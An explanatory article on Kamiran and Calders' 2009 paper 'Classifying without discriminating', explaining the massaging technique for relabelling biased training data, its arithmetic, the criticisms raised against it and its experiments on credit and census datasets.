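# Kamiran and Calders' "Classifying without discriminating" (2009) and the massaging technique

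## The problem of learning from discriminatory decisions

*Classifying without discriminating* (2009) is a six-page paper on machine learning from biased records. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, both at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, presented it at the second International Conference on Computer, Control and Communication, an IEEE meeting held in Karachi on 17 and 18 February 2009. A program that learns from past decisions will also learn any discrimination in them and apply it to new people, even where the law forbids it. Kamiran and Calders proposed "massaging" the data, which means making the least intrusive changes that remove its bias, and then training a model on the result. They reported that, on a dataset of credit approvals, the method significantly reduced discrimination in every experiment without losing too much accuracy.

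Two later papers developed the idea. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy's *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, a paper for a workshop in Miami in December 2009, framed the problem as finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. Kamiran and Calders then gathered the work into a journal article, *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, which appeared online in December 2011 and in print in 2012. The article contains the fullest statement of the problem and takes its leading example from the workshop paper.

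In that example, an employment bureau has kept records of job candidates for years and wants to automate part of the matching of candidates to jobs. Each record lists a candidate's attributes, such as sex, ethnicity and education, and has a label: positive if the company hired the candidate, negative if it did not. A learning algorithm uses these records as training data, finding patterns that connect attributes to labels, and produces a classifier, a model that predicts the label of a new candidate. If companies have systematically favoured white men for senior board positions, being a white man predicts success in the records, and an algorithm that maximises agreement with the records will use that pattern. The algorithm is working correctly, but the labels mix the companies' legitimate interest in a candidate's profile with their preference for white men, and the bureau wants to model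 only the legitimate interest.

Such labels can also arise without prejudice. Kamiran and Calders describe a hospital survey in which the interviewer around Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than colleagues elsewhere, so a model would wrongly find Eindhoven patients more anxious. Their third example is a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If family support correlates with ethnicity, then ethnicity improves the bank's estimate of risk, but using it is still illegal. The bank's data may contain no errors to correct, and a model that does not discriminate will then be less accurate. European law has required motor insurers to accept this loss of accuracy. The European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that from December 2012 they could no longer charge women less than men, although male drivers have historically had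 more accidents.

### The discrimination score

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic on which decisions should not depend. Kamiran and Calders restrict themselves to one sensitive attribute with two values, which divides people into a favoured group and a deprived group. Their measure of discrimination is a subtraction:

discrimination score = (share of the favoured group with a positive label) − (share of the deprived group with a positive label)

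The score for a classifier C uses its predictions instead of the recorded labels. It is P(C(X) = + | S = w) − P(C(X) = + | S = b), where X is a randomly drawn person, S is the sensitive attribute, and w and b are the favoured and deprived groups. A score of zero means that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, and a negative score means that the deprived group receives them at a higher rate.

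The journal article illustrates the measure with ten job applicants:

| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Native | High school | Board | + |
| Male | Native | University | Board | + |
| Male | Native | High school | Board | + |
| Male | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| Male | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| Female | Non-native | University | Education | − |
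| Female | Native | High school | Education | − |
| Female | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
| Female | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| Female | Native | High school | Board | + |

Four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded, so the score for sex is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. The choice of sensitive attribute matters a good deal, since the score for ethnicity among the same ten people is 5/6 − 1/4, or about 58 points.

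Why a difference of proportions? Kamiran and Calders start from the way a statistician would test for discrimination in hiring. The usual two-sample test computes

t = (x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the observed hiring rates of men and women, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations within each group, and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. The numerator is the discrimination score. The test as a whole bears on whether a gap exists, however, and not on how severe it is. For the ten applicants t comes to about 1.3, too little to rule out chance, while a thousand applicants with the same rates would give a value of about 14. The gap is 40 points either way. Since data mining usually works with plenty of records, Kamiran and Calders set the question of significance aside and keep the numerator.

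Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that one could argue similarly for a ratio of the two rates, or for an information-theoretic measure such as the mutual information between the sensitive attribute and the label. They prefer the difference because it makes statistical sense and is easy to read. The choice matters when positive labels are rare. Rates of 4% and 2% differ by only two points, yet members of the favoured group are twice as likely to succeed, just as in the table of applicants. For this reason, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) used a ratio in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, following the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, under which the protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Their results were qualitatively similar when they used the difference.

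### Two goals and three assumptions

Kamiran and Calders use this score to define the learning problem. Given labelled data, a sensitive attribute and a deprived group, the task is to learn a classifier with high accuracy and a low discrimination score on future cases. These goals conflict because accuracy is measured against the recorded labels, which are discriminatory. A classifier that reproduced all ten hiring outcomes would be perfectly accurate but have a discrimination score of 40 points. Any classifier with a score of zero would have to disagree with some of the recorded labels.

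To define a good solution, the journal article adds three assumptions, which it describes as strong. The goal is to find the most accurate classifier among those with a discrimination score of zero. It is odd to insist on agreement with labels that one believes to be tainted, and the article concedes that the point is debatable. It argues that any alternative needs a theory of which labels are wrong, and that such a theory would bias the evaluation towards algorithms based on the same theory. That seems a fair defence of a testing procedure, but it means that a classifier can lose measured accuracy without making fewer correct decisions. If a company wrongly rejected a woman, for example, a classifier that accepts her is counted as making an error.

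Kamiran and Calders also want a classifier that makes predictions without the sensitive attribute, though the algorithm may use the attribute during training. A classifier with access to a candidate's sex could cancel out past discrimination by applying a lower threshold to women. They call this reverse discrimination and point out that users of such a classifier may be held legally responsible for its decisions. They also find it contradictory to use an attribute to ensure that decisions do not depend on it. However, this requirement rules out the classifiers that achieve the best trade-offs between accuracy and discrimination in their own theoretical analysis, because those classifiers do use the attribute, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

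Finally, the share of positive predictions should stay close to the share of positive labels in the data, because a bank has a limited number of loans to give and a university has a limited number of places. This requirement also rules out some trivial solutions, such as a bureau rejecting every candidate, which would give a discrimination score of zero. Six of the ten applicants have positive labels, so equal rates with an unchanged total would mean jobs for three men and three women, which is one more woman and one fewer man than in the data.

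### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

The simpler remedy of deleting the sensitive attribute and training as usual fails when other attributes carry the same information. For example, suppose a classifier uses only the ten applicants' job types and predicts for each type the outcome that most of its applicants had. It accepts everyone who applied for a board or healthcare post and rejects everyone who applied in education. Nine of its ten predictions match the record, but all three education applicants are women, so it accepts all five men but only two of the five women. Its discrimination score is 60 points, compared with 40 in the data.

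Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, a term that the journal article credits to the February 2009 paper. Redlining is the practice of refusing credit to residents of certain neighbourhoods. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give an example in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. In one New York neighbourhood, 95% of residents fall into the bad credit class. The credit records don't include race, but census data show that 80% of residents are black. Even if all 5 residents in every 100 with good credit are black, 75 of the 80 black residents, or 94%, have bad credit. The rate for the whole city is 25%. A lender who follows the neighbourhood rule therefore assigns its black residents to the bad credit class at a rate at least 3.7 times the city average, even without recording race.

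For evidence from real data, Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees, classifiers that sort people by a sequence of questions about their attributes, on four unaltered datasets. They did so once with the sensitive attribute and once without it, and measured the discrimination score of the predictions:

| Dataset | Score with the attribute | Score without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
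| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | −2.07 |
| German Credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | +0.17 |

Deleting the attribute made little difference on three of the datasets, and the slight rise on Census Income is too small to matter. On the Dutch census, the score fell by about half. Deletion can therefore help, and Kamiran and Calders claim only that it does not always remove the discrimination. The figures come from a single type of classifier, but they clearly support that claim, since even the Dutch tree kept a gap of almost 18 points.

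Deleting the sensitive attribute may not satisfy the law either. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which the paper discusses, also covers less favourable treatment because of "a characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex" in question. One could also delete every attribute that correlates with the sensitive one, but accuracy suffers if those attributes help to predict who can do the job or repay the loan.

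### Earlier work and the question of priority

A year before Kamiran and Calders made the same point, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008) that removing all discriminatory attributes is not enough when other background knowledge is available. They also formulated the redlining problem precisely. Unlike Kamiran and Calders, they searched records of past decisions for discriminatory rules.

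A rule in this sense has the form "applicants with these attributes receive this decision", and its confidence is the share of matching applicants for whom it holds. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, which extends the 2008 paper, illustrates the test with another New York example. If 25% of the city's residents and 75% of its black residents fall into the bad credit class, adding race to the rule triples its confidence. The analyst sets a threshold for lawful treatment in advance and flags the rules that reach it. Ruggieri and colleagues want to give auditors, regulators and consumer councils a list of suspicious contexts, whereas Kamiran and Calders want a classifier for making future decisions.

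Searching for rules can also reveal discrimination that a single score does not show. Ruggieri and colleagues imagine a lender whose records show no sex discrimination overall, although older women find it extremely difficult to get a car loan. The discrimination score for sex would be zero or close to it, so a method designed only to bring that score to zero would not help those women.

Ruggieri and colleagues distinguish their own task, discrimination discovery, from discrimination prevention. They place the February 2009 paper under prevention, describing its approach as a "controlled distortion of the training set". Kamiran and Calders make much the same distinction, describing their work as a logical next step after detection.

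Kamiran and Calders trace discrimination-aware classification to two of their own 2009 papers, the Karachi paper and one for a Benelux conference on artificial intelligence. Zafar and colleagues write that Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini were the first to consider discrimination in data-driven decision making. Both claims could be true, since training a classifier is only one part of data-driven decision making, but the broader one is probably too generous. Ruggieri and colleagues point to a 2003 tutorial in which Chris Clifton warned that classifiers might discriminate by race in home loans, and they claim priority only for using data mining to discover discrimination. The narrower claim holds up better. Researchers in Pisa had published the phrase "discrimination-aware" and the warning about deletion the year before, but Kamiran and Calders contributed a way to train a usable classifier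 on the discriminatory records.

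## How massaging selects and changes labels

Massaging changes labels in a copy of the past records until both groups have the same share of positive ones. Kamiran and Calders set out the procedure in their journal article in five steps:

1. Train a ranker, a model that orders people by their estimated probability of a positive label, on the original records.
2. List the promotion candidates, who are members of the deprived group with a negative label, from the highest score down. List the demotion candidates, who are members of the favoured group with a positive label, from the lowest score up.
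3. Compute M, the number of pairs of labels to change.
4. Give the top M promotion candidates a positive label and the top M demotion candidates a negative one.
5. Train the base learner, the ordinary algorithm that produces the final classifier, on the altered records.

The ranker only helps choose which labels to change, so it can be a different kind of model from the final classifier. The article allows any combination of the two. According to the article, the February 2009 version used naive Bayes for both. Naive Bayes estimates the probability of a label from how common each of a person's attribute values is among people with that label, and it treats the attributes as unrelated to one another once the label is known.

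### A worked example

Kamiran and Calders demonstrate the procedure on the ten job applicants, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They print only the ranker's scores, but one can reconstruct the arithmetic from the table. Take the native woman with a high school diploma who applied for a job in education and did not get it. For each label, naive Bayes multiplies the label's overall share by the shares of people with that label who are female, who are native, who have a high school diploma and who applied in education:

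positive: 7/12 × 3/8 × 6/8 × 5/9 × 1/9 ≈ 0.0101

negative: 5/12 × 4/6 × 2/6 × 2/7 × 4/7 ≈ 0.0151

The fractions differ a little from the raw shares because the calculation adds one to every count. Without that precaution the positive product would be zero, since nobody who applied in education succeeded. Her score is 0.0101 / (0.0101 + 0.0151), or 40%. The same method gives the other scores, to within about a point:

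| List | Applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Native woman, high school, education | 40% |
| Promotion | Non-native woman, university, education | 2% |
| Promotion | Non-native woman, university, education | 2% |
| Demotion | Non-native man, high school, healthcare | 69% |
| Demotion | Native man, university, board | 89% |
| Demotion | Native man, high school, board | 98% |
| Demotion | Native man, high school, board | 98% |

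Changing one pair of labels is enough here. The woman with a score of 40% gets a positive label, and the man with a score of 69% gets a negative one. Three of the five men and three of the five women now have positive labels, so the discrimination score for sex falls from 40 percentage points to zero.

The change also increases discrimination by ethnicity, which the article does not discuss. The demoted man was the only non-native applicant with a positive label, and the promoted woman was the only native applicant without one. After massaging, all six native applicants have positive labels and all four non-native applicants have negative ones, so the discrimination score for ethnicity rises from about 58 points to 100. A naive Bayes classifier trained on the altered table without the column for sex predicts exactly these ten labels. It accepts men and women at equal rates but rejects every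 non-native applicant. Ten people are too few to show how often this would happen in practice, but no step of the algorithm prevents it.

### How many labels to change

The formula for M follows from the definition of the discrimination score. Write d_b and d_w for the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups, p_b and p_w for their numbers of positive labels, and n for the size of the whole dataset. Changing M pairs adds M positive labels to the deprived group and takes M from the favoured group, so the new score is

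(p_w − M)/d_w − (p_b + M)/d_b = score − M × (1/d_b + 1/d_w) = score − M × n/(d_b × d_w)

Setting this to zero gives

M = score × d_b × d_w / n

For the ten applicants, M = 0.40 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. When M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slightly negative score.

Massaging can change thousands of labels in a real dataset. Census Income, one of the datasets in the article, describes 48,842 people and labels each by whether he or she earns more than $50,000 a year. It contains 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and its discrimination score is 19.45%. These published figures give M = 0.1945 × 16,192 × 32,650 / 48,842, or about 2,106 pairs. Massaging the whole dataset would therefore change about 4,212 labels, or 8.6% of the total. Only about 11% of the women start with a positive label, so 2,106 promotions would more than double the number who have one. More than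 half of the women labeled as high earners in the training data would then be women whose recorded income was $50,000 or less.

Massaging changes labels in pairs because each promotion adds a positive label and each demotion removes one, so the total stays fixed, as the assumption about limited loans or places requires. No smaller set of changes would both keep the total and bring the score to zero. A promotion in the deprived group lowers the score by 1/d_b, and a demotion in the favoured group lowers it by 1/d_w. Promoting one woman and demoting another would take two changes without changing the score, and promoting a man would raise it.

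If the number of positive labels could vary, fewer changes might be enough. On Census Income, one could promote about 3,150 women, changing 6.4% of the labels, and leave the men's labels as they are. The "least intrusive modifications" that Kamiran and Calders promised in February 2009 are therefore the least intrusive only when the number of positive labels is fixed.

### Why the top of each list

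Many different sets of M pairs would bring the discrimination score to zero. Kamiran and Calders take the top of each list because they regard these people as closest to the decision border, where changing labels should reduce accuracy the least. This description is slightly imprecise, since a rejected woman with a score of 90% would head the promotion list despite being far from a border at 50%. Relabeling her is still sensible because her record resembles those of people who succeeded.

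Another argument for changing borderline labels is that prejudice may mainly affect close cases. A prejudiced employer may still hire an outstanding woman and reject a hopeless man. Kamiran and Calders rely on this idea for a related technique, preferential sampling, which duplicates and removes borderline records instead of relabeling them. *How to be fair?* (2024) offers some indirect support, since it finds that predictions become less certain as the bias in the labels grows, but this does not establish that the uncertain cases are the wrongly labelled ones.

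The size of the gap determines M, the number of pairs the algorithm changes. It works down the lists until it has changed M pairs, even if it runs out of cases about which a model is unsure. With two more pairs to change among the ten applicants, it would have promoted women with scores of 2%. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (Strotherm, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes massaging as changing only uncertain cases, which is true when M is small.

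### The cost in accuracy

The journal article also asks how much accuracy any method must give up. Kamiran and Calders begin with a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every recorded label, and prove that the best way of making it less discriminatory has a constant price. If the share of positive predictions must stay the same, then

loss of accuracy = 2 × (d_b/n) × (d_w/n) × reduction in the discrimination score

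Changing M pairs produces 2M disagreements with the record, so reducing the discrimination score to zero lowers accuracy by 2M/n. For Census Income, removing each point of discrimination lowers accuracy by 0.44 points, and removing all 19.45 points lowers it by 8.6. If the share of positive predictions may change, the loss per point is the smaller group's share of the dataset instead of 2 × (d_b/n) × (d_w/n), and the total loss drops to 6.4 points. The loss per point is highest when the two groups are equal in size, at half a point of accuracy for each point of discrimination.

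Flipping predictions reduces accuracy less when the classifier already makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time and someone flips some of its predictions at random within each group. Each flip spoils a correct prediction with probability 0.85 and fixes a wrong one with probability 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.70 correct predictions per flip. In general, Kamiran and Calders multiply the earlier accuracy loss by (2 × accuracy − 1), and the trade-off remains linear.

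A ranker allows a better choice of which predictions to flip than random selection does. One can set a separate cut-off for each group, lowering it for the deprived group and raising it for the favoured one, so that the least certain predictions change first. Many of those had close to even odds of being right, so changing them loses little accuracy. Accuracy then falls faster as the cut-offs reach people about whom the ranker is more confident. Kamiran and Calders did not prove this, but they tested it on Census Income with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which predicts from the most similar past cases) and naive Bayes. In all three, separate cut-offs did considerably better than random flips.

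Because these theoretical optima all use the sensitive attribute at prediction time, Kamiran and Calders treat them as upper limits to approach, not as methods to use. Massaging uses the attribute to make the same kind of choice in the training data, and the final classifier then predicts without it. Most criticism of massaging concerns the step from altered labels to new decisions.

### Treating like cases alike

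After massaging in the worked example, a woman with a score of 40% has a positive label and a man with a score of 69% has a negative one. Boswell and Prakash (2020), in *On the Fairness of Fake Data in Legal AI*, object that this violates the principle that like cases should be treated alike. They imagine a man called Plato, who does not belong to a protected group and whose case resembles past cases that all had positive outcomes. Massaging switches the labels of those cases to negative, so Plato loses his case.

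The scores are not neutral measures of merit, because the ranker learned them from the discriminatory labels and used sex as an input. Without the factor for sex, the naive Bayes calculation gives the woman and the man the same score, 54%, so the whole 29-point gap between them came from sex. The original decisions treated them differently even though they were like cases by this measure.

But the reply is only a partial defense of massaging. Swapping the labels of two equally promising applicants still means that one succeeds and the other fails. The choice can also be arbitrary within a group. Two of the rejected women have identical records, so if M had been 2, the algorithm would have had to promote one and not the other.

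How serious this is depends on which people one counts as alike. Strotherm and colleagues explain that a formal test of individual fairness needs a measure of similarity designed for the context. Under this test, the difference in treatment between two people must stay within a fixed multiple of the difference between them. Someone who thinks the groups differ only because of structural disadvantage will design a measure that corrects for it and may find little conflict between individual fairness and equal rates, while someone who takes the recorded differences at face value will find a good deal of conflict. Strotherm and colleagues cite the philosopher Reuben Binns for the view that group and individual fairness do not conflict in general, although they note that satisfying one can mean violating the other.

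Boswell and Prakash also object that in a common law system, a past decision stands unless a court overturns it on appeal. They find it absurd that a programmer might reverse one to balance a dataset. This objection is strong where past cases are precedents, but much weaker where they are loan files, since massaging changes neither the original file nor the original applicant's loan. The case of Plato is also a problem for the alternatives they prefer. One of these corrects a classifier's output by giving borderline members of the deprived group the positive outcome and borderline members of the favoured group the negative one, which can reverse the order of two people just as massaging does. Its advantage is that anyone can see which decisions it changed.

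In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed relabeling a person whenever similar people in the two groups had been treated significantly differently, and continuing until all the labels were consistent. Kamiran and Calders accept that the resulting data are probably more desirable legally than massaged data, because they contain fewer "illegal inconsistencies". They doubt only whether a classifier trained on such data would be free of discrimination.

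### No guarantee for new cases

The formula for M guarantees a discrimination score of zero in the altered training data, but the aim is a score of zero in the classifier's predictions. Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data is "likely" to discriminate less.

The guarantee could fail if labels are easier to predict in one group than in the other, because equal shares of positive labels would then not produce equal shares of positive predictions. Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have positive labels, so the data have a discrimination score of zero. The 30 men all hold a certificate that nobody else has, while the 30 women have the same records as the other 70 women. A classifier that predicts the more common label for each kind of record will accept the 30 men and none of the women, so its discrimination score will be 30 points. Massaging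 may itself create such a difference in predictability, since it gives new positive labels to women whose records resemble those of women who keep their negative labels.

The choice of base learner matters for the same reason. Kamiran and Calders report that massaging carries over better to new predictions with unstable learners, such as decision trees, which respond strongly to small changes in the training data. A stable learner, such as naive Bayes, tends to treat a few altered labels as noise, although the February 2009 version used naive Bayes for this step. The lack of a guarantee is manageable, because anyone with unaltered test data can measure the remaining discrimination before using the classifier.

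### Rewards for irrelevant traits

A classifier could pass that test and still treat individuals badly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, study methods that use the sensitive attribute in training but not at prediction time. A classifier trained this way can equalise two groups' rates only by using other attributes that indicate group membership. It will therefore favour people who look like typical members of the deprived group, whether or not they belong to it.

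Lipton and colleagues' main illustration is a simulated hiring record of 2,000 people. The women average 5 years of work experience and the men 11, and past hiring depended only on experience, with even odds at about 10 years. Women also have longer hair, which played no part in the decisions. An ordinary classifier trained on 70% of these people and tested on the rest was right 96% of the time, and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. Lipton and colleagues then trained a classifier under a constraint that pushed the two rates together. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's and accuracy fell to 74%, because the classifier had begun to select for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience who would have been hired under the old practice, and accepted several long-haired men who would have been turned down.

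Lipton and colleagues admit that nobody would knowingly give a hiring program the length of an applicant's hair, but they found a milder version of the effect among about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other attributes revealed gender only weakly. Even so, the constrained classifier newly rejected 43 people in the test data, including 5 women, all with profiles more typical of men.

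Both experiments used the constraint method of Zafar and colleagues, so they do not measure how large the effect would be with massaging. However, Lipton and colleagues cite the February 2009 paper among methods that use the attribute only in training, and the same reasoning applies to massaging. In the hiring example, massaging would promote women with slightly too little experience and demote men with barely enough. A base learner trained without sex as an input would then learn that, among people with about 10 years of experience, long hair is associated with a positive label. The ten-applicant example shows this on a small scale, since the final classifier equalised outcomes between the sexes by selecting on ethnicity.

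Lipton and colleagues recommend using the sensitive attribute openly, with a separate cut-off for each group. They prove that, for given acceptance rates in the two groups, no classifier that doesn't use the attribute can be more accurate than the best pair of cut-offs. Separate cut-offs also keep the order of merit within each group, and one can set them so that no woman loses a place she would otherwise have had.

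The best defence of massaging is the legal argument that Kamiran and Calders gave for their assumption. Where the law forbids an employer to apply different standards to men and women, the employer cannot use separate cut-offs, however accurate they may be. Lipton and colleagues reply that the legal status of such cut-offs is debated, and that a classifier that infers sex from other attributes deserves no more legal trust than one that uses sex directly. Removing plainly irrelevant attributes such as hair length would help, but it would not deal with attributes that both reveal a person's group and are relevant to the job.

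## What the experiments found

Massaging doesn't guarantee a low discrimination score on new cases or a small loss of accuracy, so the case for it depends on experiments. Kamiran and Calders tested it on credit records in February 2009, on a census sample in December, and on three datasets for the journal article.

### The German Credit experiment

The first test used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 people who borrowed from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Borrowers who paid every instalment on time have a good label, and the rest have a bad one. The sensitive attribute was age, with younger borrowers as the deprived group. In the February paper, Kamiran and Calders reported a significant fall in discrimination on this dataset, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. They left these results out of their journal article because the dataset is "rather small",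 and referred readers to the February paper instead.

In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) counted 190 borrowers aged 25 or under and 810 older ones. Of the younger group, 42.1% had bad labels, compared with 27.2% of the older group, so the discrimination score is about 15 points. The formula for M gives 23 pairs, so massaging the whole dataset would change 23 of the younger group's 80 bad labels to good and 23 of the older group's 590 good labels to bad. Exactly 70% of each group would then have a good label. This would change 4.6% of all labels, roughly half the share that Census Income requires.

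The dataset has enough young borrowers to show a large fall in discrimination, but too few to measure it precisely. If a classifier's true acceptance rate were 70% for both groups, a sample of this size would still show a gap of at least 3.7 points in either direction about one time in three, by chance. A remaining discrimination score of two or three points would therefore be hard to tell from zero.

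### The age cut-off of 25

Massaging needs two groups, so applying it to age requires a cut-off. According to *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), Kamiran and Calders found the greatest difference between age groups at 25. Choosing the cut-off with the largest gap makes the test demanding, but some of that gap reflects chance variation, so the gap at 25 is likely to be smaller in a new sample of borrowers. The procedure doesn't show that 25 is a natural boundary for age discrimination elsewhere.

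Later researchers also used the age cut-off of 25. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* applied it to seven credit datasets, including one from Taiwan. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) used it on personal loans from a Romanian bank to keep the results comparable with other studies, although a statistical analysis of those loans suggested a split at 23. *FairContrast* (2025) used it on German Credit for the original reason, that this split had the highest potential for discriminatory impact.

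These studies do not all put people aged exactly 25 in the same age group. One function for loading German Credit in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit (AIF360) puts them in the younger group and cites the February 2009 paper as the source of the division. Le Quy and colleagues also put them in the younger group. Another AIF360 loading function puts them in the older group, as do the Romanian study and Responsibly, a separate toolkit that also cites the 2009 paper. The difference could matter for the 80% rule, a legal test. By Le Quy and colleagues' count, the younger group's rate of good labels is 79.5% of the older group's, which narrowly fails the test, and moving the 25-year-olds might be enough to change that result.

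### Weaknesses of the credit data

German Credit is the third most used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that found it in 35 articles. The survey's main complaint is that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data. The dataset combines sex with marital status in one column, where a single code covers both single men and women who are married, divorced or separated. The original documentation wrongly implied that the column revealed each borrower's sex, and researchers continued to extract it for years after a corrected version of the dataset appeared in 2019. Le Quy and colleagues, for example, reported 690 men and 310 women. Kamiran and Calders avoided this error by choosing age instead.

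Other weaknesses do affect their experiment. The data are half a century old and cover only people the bank had already approved, so they cannot be used to tell whether it turned young applicants away unfairly. Whoever assembled the sample also included extra bad borrowers to balance the two labels, so the 30% rate of bad labels is not the bank's real rate.

Kanubala, Valera and Gupta add in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* that the amount and duration of a loan are also decisions, and may be discriminatory. If the bank gave young borrowers harsher terms, those terms may have caused some of their missed payments. A classifier that treats the terms as ordinary facts about the applicant could then pass the unfairness on. Massaging would not change the terms, because it changes only labels.

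Accuracy is also a crude measure of success for a lender, because it counts accepting a bad borrower and refusing a good one as equal errors. The documentation in Responsibly sets the cost of the first error at five times that of the second. By that measure, if the recorded labels are right, each of the 23 promotions would cost five times as much as each of the 23 demotions.

### Census Income

The December 2009 workshop paper used a larger dataset, a one-third sample of Census Income covering about 16,000 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy evaluated their classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts and predicted the labels in each part using a classifier trained on the other nine. They altered only the training parts. One nearest-neighbour classifier had a discrimination score of 16.76% without massaging and 4.98%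 with it. Massaging removed about 70% of the discrimination from the predictions, although it had removed all of it from the training labels.

The Census Income records come from an American survey of March 1994. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task of predicting who earned more than $50,000 contrived and the threshold arbitrary, and warns that both accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to where the threshold is set. It nonetheless found the dataset in 118 articles, more than any other. It suggests that influential early papers, including the December 2009 one, probably helped to make such datasets standard, which gave new researchers a strong incentive to keep using them.

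### The larger comparison

For the journal article, Kamiran and Calders used the whole of Census Income and added two datasets:

| Dataset | Records used | Sensitive attribute | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 48,842 | Sex | Income above or below $50,000 |
| Dutch census of 2001 | 60,420 | Sex | High-level or low-level occupation |
| Communities and Crimes | 1,994 | Black share of the population, in two bands | Major or minor level of violent crime |

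The records in the last dataset describe American communities, not individuals. The Dutch census dataset originally had 189,725 records, but Kamiran and Calders removed minors, people with unknown occupations and people in some middle-level professions. Removing the middle-level professions probably made the two remaining classes easier to tell apart.

Kamiran and Calders tried massaging with two rankers, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour model with seven neighbours. They also tested preferential sampling, reweighing, which gives records different weights, and uniform sampling, which duplicates and drops records at random within each group. They combined each of these five ways of preparing the data with five base learners (naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three and seven neighbours), giving 25 combinations, all with default settings. For comparison,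 they trained the same learners on unaltered data, and again after deleting the sensitive attribute and then, one at a time, the attributes most correlated with it.

On Census Income, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best trade-offs between discrimination and accuracy, with reweighing and uniform sampling somewhat behind. Almost every combination did better than deleting attributes. Results on the other two datasets were similar, with discrimination falling considerably from about 40% and little loss of accuracy. Measuring from 40% makes the methods look more effective than they were on the Dutch census, where deleting the sex column alone had already reduced a decision tree's discrimination to about 18%.

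The article's most precise figures are for preferential sampling. With a decision tree on Census Income, it reduced discrimination from 16.48% to 3.32%, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. With the seven-neighbour classifier, discrimination fell from 17.93% to 0.11%. Kamiran and Calders present massaging's results mainly in charts, and describe its pairing with a decision tree only as "promising". Since both methods use a ranker to find borderline people, the preferential sampling figures give some idea of what such selection can achieve, but they do not measure massaging.

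About 76% of the people in Census Income earn $50,000 or less, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, with a discrimination score of zero. The unaltered decision tree was only about 10 points more accurate than that, and preferential sampling lost 1.75 points, roughly a sixth of the improvement. This is still a good trade-off, because by the formulas in the same article, flipping the tree's predictions at random would have lowered accuracy by between 3 and 4 points for the same reduction in discrimination.

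Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two kinds of classifier built to avoid discrimination. On Census Income, among results with a discrimination score between 0 and 4%, the preprocessing methods clearly beat a modified naive Bayes and roughly matched a modified decision tree. This comparison pooled all the preprocessing methods, so it doesn't show how massaging alone would have performed. Preprocessing has the practical advantage of working with any base learner, including the one that best suits the data.

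The experiments measured discrimination for one sensitive attribute at a time, so they do not show whether equalising outcomes by sex increased or reduced discrimination by race. Le Quy and colleagues found a direct statistical link between sex and race in Census Income and took it to suggest that a classifier made fair for one would also be fair for the other. The link alone cannot establish this, because it does not determine whose labels massaging changes. Among the ten job applicants, where sex and ethnicity were unrelated, massaging for sex increased discrimination by ethnicity.

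### How the choice of learner changes the result

Kamiran and Calders tested the idea that massaging works better with unstable learners by varying k in a nearest-neighbour classifier. They massaged the data with a naive Bayes ranker and tried every odd value of k from 1 to 19. With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the most similar person in the training data, so one changed label can change a prediction. With k = 19, it uses the majority label among the 19 most similar people, so a few changed labels may not affect the prediction.

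Both discrimination and accuracy rose slightly as k increased, with discrimination staying below 4% and accuracy between about 80% and 82%. Kamiran and Calders conclude that people should choose an unstable learner if they care most about low discrimination, but may prefer a stable one if they care most about accuracy.

The finding about discrimination fits Kamiran and Calders' explanation well. The finding about accuracy is harder to interpret. Even on unaltered data, a nearest-neighbour classifier often becomes more accurate as k rises from 1, because its predictions no longer depend on a single neighbour that may be unusual. Some of the gain may therefore not have come from massaging.

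Vegter (2021), in a master's thesis at the Erasmus School of Economics, found a different limitation: the methods could not adjust when the test data contained a different amount of bias from the training data. This matters for any organisation that trains a model on old records, since its applicants or its own practices may have changed. Kamiran and Calders' cross-validation could not have revealed the problem, because it draws the training and test parts from the same data. Vegter still rated massaging or reweighing as the best option overall when combined with XGBoost, a method that adds together many decision trees.

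### Accuracy against biased labels

Accuracy in all these tests means agreement with the recorded labels. Those labels may be discriminatory, so accuracy can fail to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one.

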